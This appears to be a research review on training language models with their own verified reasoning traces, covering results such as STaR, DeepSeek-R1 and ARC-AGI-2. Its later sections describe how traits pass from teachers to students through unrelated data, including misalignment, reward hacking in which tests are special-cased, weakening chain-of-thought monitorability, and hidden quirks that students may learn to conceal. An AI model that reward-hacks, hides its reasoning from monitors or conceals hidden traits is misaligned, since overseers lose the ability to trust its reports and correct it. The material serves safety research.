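STaR (2022) and ReST-EM (2023) are early versions of this loop for natural problems. Both start from questions that have known answers but no worked solutions. In STaR, the model writes one solution to each question, and the developer fine-tunes the original base model on the solutions that reach the right answer. The fine-tuned model then writes the solutions for the next round. ReST-EM samples several solutions to each question and keeps every correct one. Neither method makes the questions longer from round to round.

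In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared both with reinforcement learning on the same questions. They first fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on about 1,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 so that they could reason at length. The models then practised on several thousand more questions from a medical exam or school mathematics. The table shows the three models' average accuracy, measured after three rounds for the self-training methods.

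| Training | Medical questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 traces only | 49.9% | 75.0% |
| STaR | 49.3% | 80.4% |
| ReST-EM, ten solutions per question | 55.7% | 83.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 56.6% | 81.7% |
| HSIR, the new method | 57.6% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces for all questions | 59.8% | 81.2% |

Sampling ten solutions instead of one made a large difference, especially on the medical questions, where STaR didn't help. Reinforcement learning was slightly better than ReST-EM on medicine and slightly worse on mathematics, so these results don't favour either.

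Even the largest model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of about 8,300 medical questions, so these were left out of its training data. HSIR recovers some of them. If a failed trace states the right answer at some point and then moves away from it, HSIR cuts the trace there and has the model answer immediately. This requires knowing the right answer, and it can't help with questions where no trace mentions that answer. Zhong and colleagues call these "absolutely hard queries" and skip them.

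Some of the traces that pass the filter may also reach the right answer by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time. The filter is therefore weakest on the questions where a correct trace would be most valuable.

Self-training also shortened the chain of thought. Average output fell from 1,536 tokens to 1,288 with STaR, 1,114 with ReST-EM and 896 with HSIR, which removes repetitive traces. One likely reason is that the models could write at most 2,048 tokens when generating training data, so longer solutions could never pass the filter. These methods raised accuracy on questions like those in training, but the results above don't include problems that were longer by any of the four measures.

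### DeepSeek-R1 and later practice

DeepSeek used filtered traces as one stage in training R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to the company's report, the main steps were:

1. Fine-tune the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand long traces, then train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
2. Sample several solutions to each problem from the resulting model, and discard those that are wrong or hard to read. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples.
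3. Add about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions.
4. Fine-tune the original base model on the whole mixture.
5. Train the result by reinforcement learning again.

The teacher in step 4 is a later version of the student, since both come from the same base model. Returning to the base model discards any unwanted behavior that reinforcement learning left in the parameters, unless it also appears in the traces. The other examples keep the model from training only on reasoning problems.

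DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on these 800,000 examples, and people often confuse the two uses. The smaller models were distilled from a much stronger teacher, so their success is not evidence that a model can extend its own reasoning.

The same step appears in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a July report on a vision-language model for agents in the physical world. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the developers took questions that had answers but no worked solutions and had the model write four traces for each. They kept the traces whose answers passed the scoring rule from reinforcement learning and trained a clean copy of the pretrained model on them, before a second stage of reinforcement learning. They describe reinforcement learning as an expensive way to scale reasoning, so they use the traces to extend what the model learned from it to many more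 questions. With only four attempts per question, the method will rarely produce a usable trace for a problem the model nearly always gets wrong.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) shows how much the filter matters at this scale. It fine-tuned GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model, on 1,181 of the model's own traces from long agent tasks. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 0.421 after training on filtered traces, but 0.205 after training on unfiltered ones, which was lower than before training. The two sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. The test compared the trained model with the untrained one on fixed benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the model trained on filtered traces could complete longer tasks than its teacher.

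### Verified traces on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few example grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Every answer is either right or wrong, so the puzzles are well suited to filtering.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on its own correct traces. The model first attempted the puzzles in the official training set, usually twice each, and solved 959 of 1,076 test grids. Nguyen and Trinh added correct traces for harder puzzles from the public evaluation set, then removed any trace that hit the token limit, repeated itself or contained phrases like "best guess". This left 1,036 traces. Their median length was about 12,000 tokens overall and about 38,000 for the harder puzzles.

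Fine-tuning had no measurable effect on accuracy. With one attempt per grid and a limit of 64,000 tokens of reasoning, the fine-tuned model solved 63 of 172 grids and the original solved 57. The fine-tuned model solved 29 grids that the original missed and missed 23 that the original solved, a difference that chance could easily explain. The original model solved 64 in another run with more random sampling. The training data included solutions to the puzzles behind 90 of the 172 grids, all of which the original model had solved at least once. Each model solved 46 of these 90 grids, so training did not make the model more reliable even on puzzles whose solutions it had seen.

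One explanation is that the model learned little new from the traces, since it could already solve 89% of the grids in the training set. It had more to learn from the harder puzzles, but there were only 136 traces for them, and it learned less from those. Its average loss per token fell by 20% on traces for the training puzzles but only 7% on traces for the harder ones.

A later version added traces for harder grids, with up to eight attempts at each, but didn't clearly improve on the first fine-tuned model. It solved 63 grids at the 64,000-token limit, compared with 62 for the first model under the same procedure. At a limit of 32,000 tokens, it solved 42, compared with 51 for the first model.

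The official score on hidden puzzles rose from 26.8 to 44.0, but the first run with the fine-tuned model scored only 28.2. Most of the gain came from changes in how the model used its twelve hours of computing time. For instance, each grid got one long attempt before any grid got a second, and the model wrote a program to check its rule against the examples.

Nguyen and Trinh also tried to get traces for unsolved puzzles by giving a teacher the answer and telling it not to mention that it had been given one. Another company's model solved 8 of 16 previously unsolved grids this way, but all eight traces mentioned the answer. STaR had earlier done something similar with questions its model had failed.

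Training on explanations written with knowledge of the rule gave worse results. After training on a mixture of 1,284 such explanations and 769 ordinary traces, the model solved 9 of 172 grids, compared with 37 for the model trained only on its own traces. In 149 of the 172 attempts, it began with the words "Solution summary" and got the answer wrong. It had learned to state a rule without searching for one. The mixture also differed from the original data in other ways, which may have contributed to the lower score.

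### Problems that a model sets itself

If a program can supply the right answers, a model can train on problems that neither it nor any person has solved. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, write small Lua programs and predict what each would print. An interpreter then ran the programs to get the true output. If the model got a program wrong at least once in four tries, Schröder added it to the training set with its true output as the label. This was done in three rounds, which added 300, 600 and 1,200 programs. Each round started again from the base model and trained it on all the programs collected so far.

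On a new exam of 2,340 programs, accuracy averaged over four repetitions of the whole experiment rose as follows:

| Training | Programs in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.3% |
| Round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| Round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| Round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| One round, with programs from the base model | 2,100 | 14.6% |

Repeated rounds may have added little beyond the extra data. Three rounds and one round of the same size differed by 2.1 points (95% interval −0.2 to 4.6).

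The interpreter mattered because the model could not have labelled these programs reliably by voting. The original model's majority answer over four tries was right 8.1% of the time, no better than a single answer. The interpreter supplied the true outputs, so the training set could include programs whose outputs the model had never predicted correctly.

But the labels were bare outputs with no chain of thought, and the trained model answered without reasoning. When the original model reasoned before answering, it got at least 47.3% right, nearly three times as many as the trained model. Training taught the model to directly answer some questions it could probably already solve by reasoning, much as SECToR's model learned fast addition from slow addition. In an earlier part of the project, Schröder trained the model on its own verified reasoning, and accuracy on new types of program didn't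 show the steady rise that the test required.

The problems the model wrote also didn't get harder as fast as the model improved. In the first round, 84 to 93% of them were hard enough to enter the training set, but by the third only about half were. A model that writes its own problems doesn't necessarily write longer or harder ones as it improves.

### Own traces or a stronger model's?

A model's own traces are easier for it to imitate, while a stronger model's can contain knowledge and methods it lacks. Zhong and colleagues' results may show both advantages. DeepSeek-R1's traces were the most useful for medicine, where a small model may not know a fact, but on school mathematics the models did better with their own. However, the amounts of training data differed greatly, with ReST-EM having an average of 53,600 traces by the third round and DeepSeek-R1 supplying about 8,100. All the models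 had also first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, which influenced the ones they then generated.

*Hint Tuning* includes a more direct comparison, with 1,000 training examples from each source. The method aims to shorten reasoning, so it cuts each trace to the shortest opening part that lets an ordinary model solve the problem. The test used two competitions with 30 problems each:

| Training traces | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
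|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| The model's own | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1's | 43.3% | 26.7% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that similarity to the student matters more than the teacher's ability, but their evidence is thin. On AIME, the two students differ by two problems, and both did much worse than the original model. On HMMT, they differ by eight problems, but what appears to be the same method scored 53.3% in this comparison and 32.7% in the paper's main results, which average 16 answers to each problem. Since the score can change by 20 points between two tests of one method, the eight-problem gap can't settle which method is better.

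Training on only the correct traces also did worse than training on all of the model's traces in this experiment, scoring 43.3% on AIME and 33.3% on HMMT. This seems to contradict the result for GLM-4.6, but here the filter cut the training set from 1,000 examples to 421 and removed most of the long attempts at hard problems. Repeating the test with equal numbers of traces at each length would show whether the wrong answers themselves were useful.

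It is unclear how strongly the ARC-AGI-2 experiments favour a model's own traces. A model trained only on its own traces scored 44.0 on the hidden puzzles, while a model whose final training set took a quarter of its traces from other models scored 29.0 under identical conditions. Nguyen and Trinh didn't establish why. One possible cause is that the mixed model tended to finish its reasoning later, so the limit of 56,000 tokens per attempt cut off more of it. On the public puzzles, where the limit was 64,000 tokens, the mixed model solved 60 grids and the other model 62. However, the mixed model had trained on many of those puzzles.

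How easily a student model can imitate reasoning traces does not reliably predict what it will learn from them. In the comparison described earlier, Li and colleagues found that students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces reached a lower training loss than those trained on gpt-oss's (0.2 to 0.3, against about 0.6) but did worse on new problems. For one student, three quarters of the tokens in DeepSeek-R1's traces had become almost perfectly predictable, so the low average loss mostly reflected tokens that carried little of the reasoning.

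For problems that a model almost never solves, a stronger teacher has an obvious advantage, as the competition results in *Phantom Gains* showed.

### Building long problems from short ones

Chaining short natural problems makes longer tasks whose length can be counted, and a program can compute a chain's answer from the known answers to its parts. *R-Horizon* (2025) links mathematics problems by replacing a number in one problem with an expression that uses the previous answer. For example, if the first answer is 12 and the next problem needs the number 5, the next problem gives it as the first answer minus 7.

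Reasoning models from 2025 did much worse on chains of problems than their accuracy on single problems would suggest. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single AIME 2025 problems but only 24.6% of chains of five. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of those chains. The models often stopped after answering only some of the problems. They also tended to check only the problem they were working on, so they missed mistakes in earlier ones.

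The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The reward depended only on the last answer in each chain.

| Training | One MATH500 problem | Chain of eight | One AIME 2024 problem | Chain of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 11.8% | 48.3% | 16.4% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% | 57.9% | 16.7% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% | 65.4% | 34.1% |
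| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% | 62.9% | 34.8% |

Training on single problems made the model better at single problems but not at chains of problems. After training on chains of four, it solved half of the chains of eight, while the original model solved about one in eight of them. This is evidence of length generalization on natural problems, though the individual problems in the longer chains were no harder than those in training. The model mainly had to keep going, carry results forward and divide its effort, whereas a long proof also requires deciding what the steps should be.

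*h1* tested a weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on chains of school mathematics problems. Training began with single problems and moved up to chains of five, one length at a time. The table shows accuracy at each length, including three lengths longer than any in training.

| Problems in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
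| Trained on single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on chains of one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

Motwani and colleagues explain this with a second kind of reliability. Let $s_j$ be the chance that the first $j$ answers are all right. They write

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1},$$

where $p$ is accuracy on a single problem and $\sigma_j$ is the chance of handling the extra demands of position $j$, such as finding and using the previous answer. For the original model, two independent problems would give 0.828², or 69%, but it solved 35% of the pairs, so $\sigma_2$ was about 0.51. Training on single problems left it at about 0.49, while training on chains raised it to 0.79.

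The order of training mattered too. Each stage improved accuracy at the next length, so the model succeeded often enough at that length to learn from it. For example, training on up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. Mixing all five lengths from the start, with the same amount of computation, reduced accuracy on pairs to 12.7%. The paper also shows mathematically that training only on the full length requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with length, because almost every attempt fails. Under its assumptions, gradual training needs only polynomially many. Lee and colleagues lengthened sums one digit at a time for the same reason.

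In *h1*, the gains on chains of more than five problems are small, at 2 to 4 percentage points. But with 128 attempts at each chain, the trained model still solved more of them than the original model did. This is evidence that the trained model can find solutions the original would hardly ever find, and doesn't just find the same ones more often. The training also raised accuracy on ordinary competition problems, from 5.1% to 10.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 6.9% after reinforcement learning on single school problems.

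*Composition-RL* (2026) found larger gains one step past the training length. It trained models on pairs of problems and tested them on chains of three. A four-billion-parameter model reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% for one trained on the original single problems. For models with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

Training a model on the separate steps of a problem often isn't enough for it to solve the whole problem. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models either on single operations on data structures such as lists or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations often improved performance on those operations but didn't reliably help with sequences.

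The arrangement of a problem's steps also affects its difficulty, so problems with the same number of steps can be easier or harder. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and puzzles whose solutions arranged the operations in new ways. They learned evenly balanced calculations before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle with calculations nested on the right, such as 9 − (8 ÷ (5 − 1)).

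These experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether fine-tuning on stored traces would work as well. *Marathoner* (2026) fine-tunes on traces from chained tasks, but a stronger model generated them. It groups 15,000 computer tasks into 3,000 longer ones, adds 50,000 single tasks, and has Kimi K3 attempt them all in three agent programs. It then trains a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 40,820 successful traces, so any long trace it trains on comes from a task that Kimi K3 could already complete.

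A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same chains of two to four problems, then test both on chains of eight. One copy would train by reinforcement learning and the other on its own correct traces, with the same number of attempts. A third copy could train on traces made by joining the model's correct solutions to single problems, which would supply long traces even for chains that the model never solves as a whole.

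## What do the traces pass on besides skill?

A student can learn its teacher's preferences and bad habits from reasoning traces, even if every trace has been checked and ends in the right answer, because fine-tuning teaches the student to reproduce the whole trace. The answer is only one token in a 650-token arithmetic trace like those Yu and colleagues used.

People rarely read the rest. At five minutes per trace, reading the 600,000 reasoning examples used to train DeepSeek-R1 would take one person about 25 years of full-time work.

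### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can acquire another model's preference from text that has nothing to do with it. They named the effect subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the main experiment, which went as follows:

1. A system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) tells the teacher that it loves owls.
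2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining sequences.

The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed 23% to 38% of the outputs and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest.

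Cloud and colleagues also trained students on chains of thought for mathematics problems, again after filtering. These students also acquired their teacher's preferences, more strongly for some traits than for others. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's chains of thought became misaligned, meaning that they had a broad tendency to give harmful or untruthful answers.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared mathematics with other text in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B to give bad advice or bad critiques on medicine or sport, then used them as teachers for fresh copies. On test questions of the same types, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The table shows the students' rates.

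| What the student trained on | Ordinary requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Its own text, with the teacher scoring each token | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's text and its probabilities for every possible token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The mathematics dataset also passed on some misalignment, but much less, even though it was over six times as large. Fine-tuning itself is unlikely to be the cause, because training misaligned students with an aligned teacher made them behave almost like the original model again.

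The middle row shows a risk of on-policy data, even though such data can reduce forgetting. On ordinary requests, a student trained on its own text picked up more misalignment than one trained on the teacher's. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, removing the student's misaligned outputs before each update made no difference.

### Why a shared base model matters

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher passed on a trait to the student only if the two shared a base model or had closely matching behaviour. A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and one small training step $\delta$ gives the teacher a trait. The step follows the direction in which the trait's loss $L$ falls fastest, so up to a constant, $\delta = -\nabla L$.

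Now take some unrelated text, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on it respond to each parameter. The trait changes the teacher's outputs by $J\delta$. A student that takes a small step to reduce the squared difference moves by $\eta J^\top J\delta$, which changes the trait's loss by

$$\Delta L \approx \nabla L \cdot \eta J^\top J\delta = -\eta\,|J\delta|^2 \le 0 .$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the trait, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs respond differently, and the square is replaced by a product of two different terms, which can be positive or negative. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the argument covers only a single step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

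In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal vectors in a particular direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students hardly picked up the trait. The shift also changes which numbers a model is likely to write, but differently in each model, so a student from another model family picks up little of the trait from the teacher's numbers.

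In self-training, the teacher and student share a base model, as subliminal learning requires, but a trait can only pass to a student that lacks it. A model that trains on unfiltered samples of its own current output, under the same prompt, has no new traits to learn. The risk arises when the teacher differs from the student, for example because it was given extra instructions or trained further. When DeepSeek went back to its base model to train R1, subliminal learning could have brought back unwanted behaviour from the reinforcement-learning stage, even if no trace visibly contained it.

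### How strong is the effect?

Later experiments confirmed the effect, but not for every preference or model. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reproduced the animal experiment and extended it to politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. But for elephants, dogs and tigers, the student named the teacher's preferred animal less often than the control did. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

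Whether a trait is passed on depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how complex a change they can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for wolves appeared in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. When they trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training.

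Developers who train all of a model's parameters may therefore have less to worry about. It is hard to know how much less, because Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public.

How often a trait appears also depends on the system prompt. At rank 32, the share of answers mentioning wolves fell from 50% to 20% when Nief and colleagues replaced the system prompt from training with a different one. A safety test that uses the wrong prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use.

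Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait survives many rounds of training on model output. They fine-tuned a teacher to mention owls whenever it named a favourite animal, had it write numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Each copy then wrote the numbers used to train the next, for ten generations. The share of answers mentioning owls fell from 100% in the teachers to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. These averages come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because most of the teacher's output passed the filter.

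Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but its internal vectors still showed the shift on every question. Each generation started again from the base model, whereas Lee and colleagues' loop keeps training the same model. Vo and colleagues leave open whether a trait would fade or grow in such a loop.

### Right answers that teach bad habits

A trace can also pass an answer check while openly showing an unwanted habit. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post, studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. A program could pass every test only by handling the incorrect one as a special case, which counted as a hack.

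Researchers told a model to pass the tests even if this meant cheating, and it cheated 28% of the time. They then sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only honest ones, and fine-tuned the model on these without the instruction. The model then cheated more on new problems of the same kind, even though all the training examples were honest.

The reasoning in the traces probably explains much of this. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. Some included reasoning about whether to cheat but ended with an honest program. The student learned to reason about the tests without being told to, and sometimes acted on that reasoning.

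Subliminal learning may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same traces also increased cheating in GPT-4o. In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often before training, the traces reduced cheating, but by less than training with the original instruction did.

The dataset had only 146 examples, and the researchers tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They didn't train a model on the programs without the reasoning, a comparison that would show how much the reasoning matters. They think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models cheat.

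Still, self-training often involves the same risky change of prompt between generating the traces and training on them. STaR, for instance, gives the model the right answer as a hint on questions it got wrong, then leaves the hint out of the training data.

Keeping the original prompt seems to help. When the training data kept the instruction to cheat, the honest examples reduced cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with an instruction that pointed to a loophole used the loophole almost every time, but hardly ever once the instruction was removed. In the same paper, models learned to cheat when as little as 1% of the distillation data contained cheating, so a filter has to bring contamination below that level.

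### Do the traces still show how the model reasoned?

Developers can look for signs of bad behaviour in a model's chain of thought, but this only works if the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations call such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety.

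*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how closely a trace reflects what shaped the answer, from monitorability, which is whether a reader can detect a particular behaviour from the trace. A trace that mentions copying a hint but misdescribes the calculation is unfaithful, but a reader can still use it to detect the copying.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that a model learns to write whatever helps it produce a high-scoring answer, which may not be what a reader needs. They trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly and had another model rate its traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

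This matters because self-training can also shorten reasoning, as it did in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. Shorter reasoning isn't always worse for oversight, though. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training for brevity usually reduced faithfulness but had little effect on whether traces revealed an outside influence on the answer. Some methods shortened the reasoning by 40% to 65% with no loss of faithfulness.

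Further training can also repair some of the damage. Anwar and colleagues had the model write $n$ chains of thought $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for a problem $x$, each with an output $o_i$, and rewarded chains that made their own output easy to predict:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\ln\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)} .$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the output and $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose an output has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% after each of three others. The average is 35%, so the logarithm of the ratio, 80/35, is 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four chains, the logarithm is zero. This training recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. The reward would probably help less with addition, where every sound chain leads to the same output.

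Traces can also become less accurate while the answers improve. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's traces for medical exam questions and checked each step before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.1% |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |
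| Steps with a factual error, where both models answered correctly | 22.1% | 37.5% |

A language model judged the steps, but two clinicians who each reviewed 450 of them also found that the error rate rose by about 13 percentage points. The teacher's own error rate was only 17.3%, so the student seems to have learned to write like an expert without having an expert's knowledge. The 4.3% of training traces that the teacher wrote after seeing the answer accounted for about a quarter of the increase. A weaker starting model, Mistral-7B, made fewer errors after training, perhaps because it had more medicine to learn from the traces.

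These results come from distilling a different model, and researchers haven't run the same audit on a self-training loop. According to *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), it is unclear whether distillation and similar training make reasoning more faithful or only more useful. Training on traces at least gives the model practice at writing them. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and responses can quickly make a reasoning model stop producing complete traces.

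### Steps written by a looped teacher

In RELAY, a separate output layer generates the looped teacher's steps, which are never fed back into the teacher. Training forces the teacher's internal vectors to contain enough information for each step, but they can also contain results that don't appear in any step. The trace therefore shows a valid way to solve the problem, but the teacher may not have solved it exactly that way.

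Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, proved that written steps can leave out most of a computation. They designed a looped transformer that carries out $L$ steps for every token it writes, so its trace shows only every $L$-th state. With $L = 10$, a 1,000-step computation leaves a trace of about 100 tokens. The construction is mathematical, and they present its relevance to real models as conjecture. RELAY has one iteration per written step, which limits how much a trace can leave out.

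The student model takes its own earlier steps as input. One could measure how much the later steps depend on them by changing a step and checking whether the rest of the solution changes to match.

The looped teacher is probably less likely to pass on hidden traits than an earlier version of the student would be, because its architecture and parameters differ from the student's. Its traces are weaker evidence of how it reached its answers, but this hardly matters for arithmetic, where anyone can check the steps.

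### Reading, filtering and rewriting the traces

A trace is text that people can inspect before training, unlike a change to a model's parameters. Reading a random sample of a few hundred traces will usually reveal a problem that affects 1% of the dataset. A language model can then search the full dataset and remove or rewrite similar traces. In the reward-hacking experiment, a search for traces that discuss the tests would have found half of the data.

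Hidden traits are much harder to detect. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model that favored pandas from ordinary ones. Given one example of each, it would pick the right one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Rewriting can even introduce a trait, so whoever rewrites traces with a model needs to trust that model as well. Gisler and colleagues had a dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. Students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points.

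Tasks with a single right output, such as reverse addition, offer better protection against passing on the teacher's preferences, because the text of a correct answer can't carry them. The teacher has far more choice when it writes a list of ten three-digit numbers. But reducing the choice doesn't always reduce the effect. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that single-digit numbers passed on preferences more strongly than three-digit ones.

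A misaligned teacher can also pass on its misalignment without writing any of the training text, if it supplies the probabilities for each token. In one of Askin and colleagues' experiments, students trained on the reference answers to mathematics problems, and a misaligned teacher provided only the probabilities. The students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, over three times the original rate.

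The filter can also be a source of traits. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a student can acquire a judge model's traits from the judge's scores alone. A model that decides which traces to keep might have a similar influence, though its yes-or-no decisions contain less information than scores.

It is therefore worth testing the teacher directly, as Gisler and colleagues suggest, and then testing the student with the system prompts used in training. Tests should also cover related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick up a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one.

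Questioning a student can also help reveal what is wrong with its teacher. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that students distilled from models with hidden quirks described those quirks in detail when asked. For some quirks, the students confessed often early in training and less often later, possibly because they learned the quirk before they learned to conceal it. An auditor using this method should therefore question the student throughout training, not just at the end.
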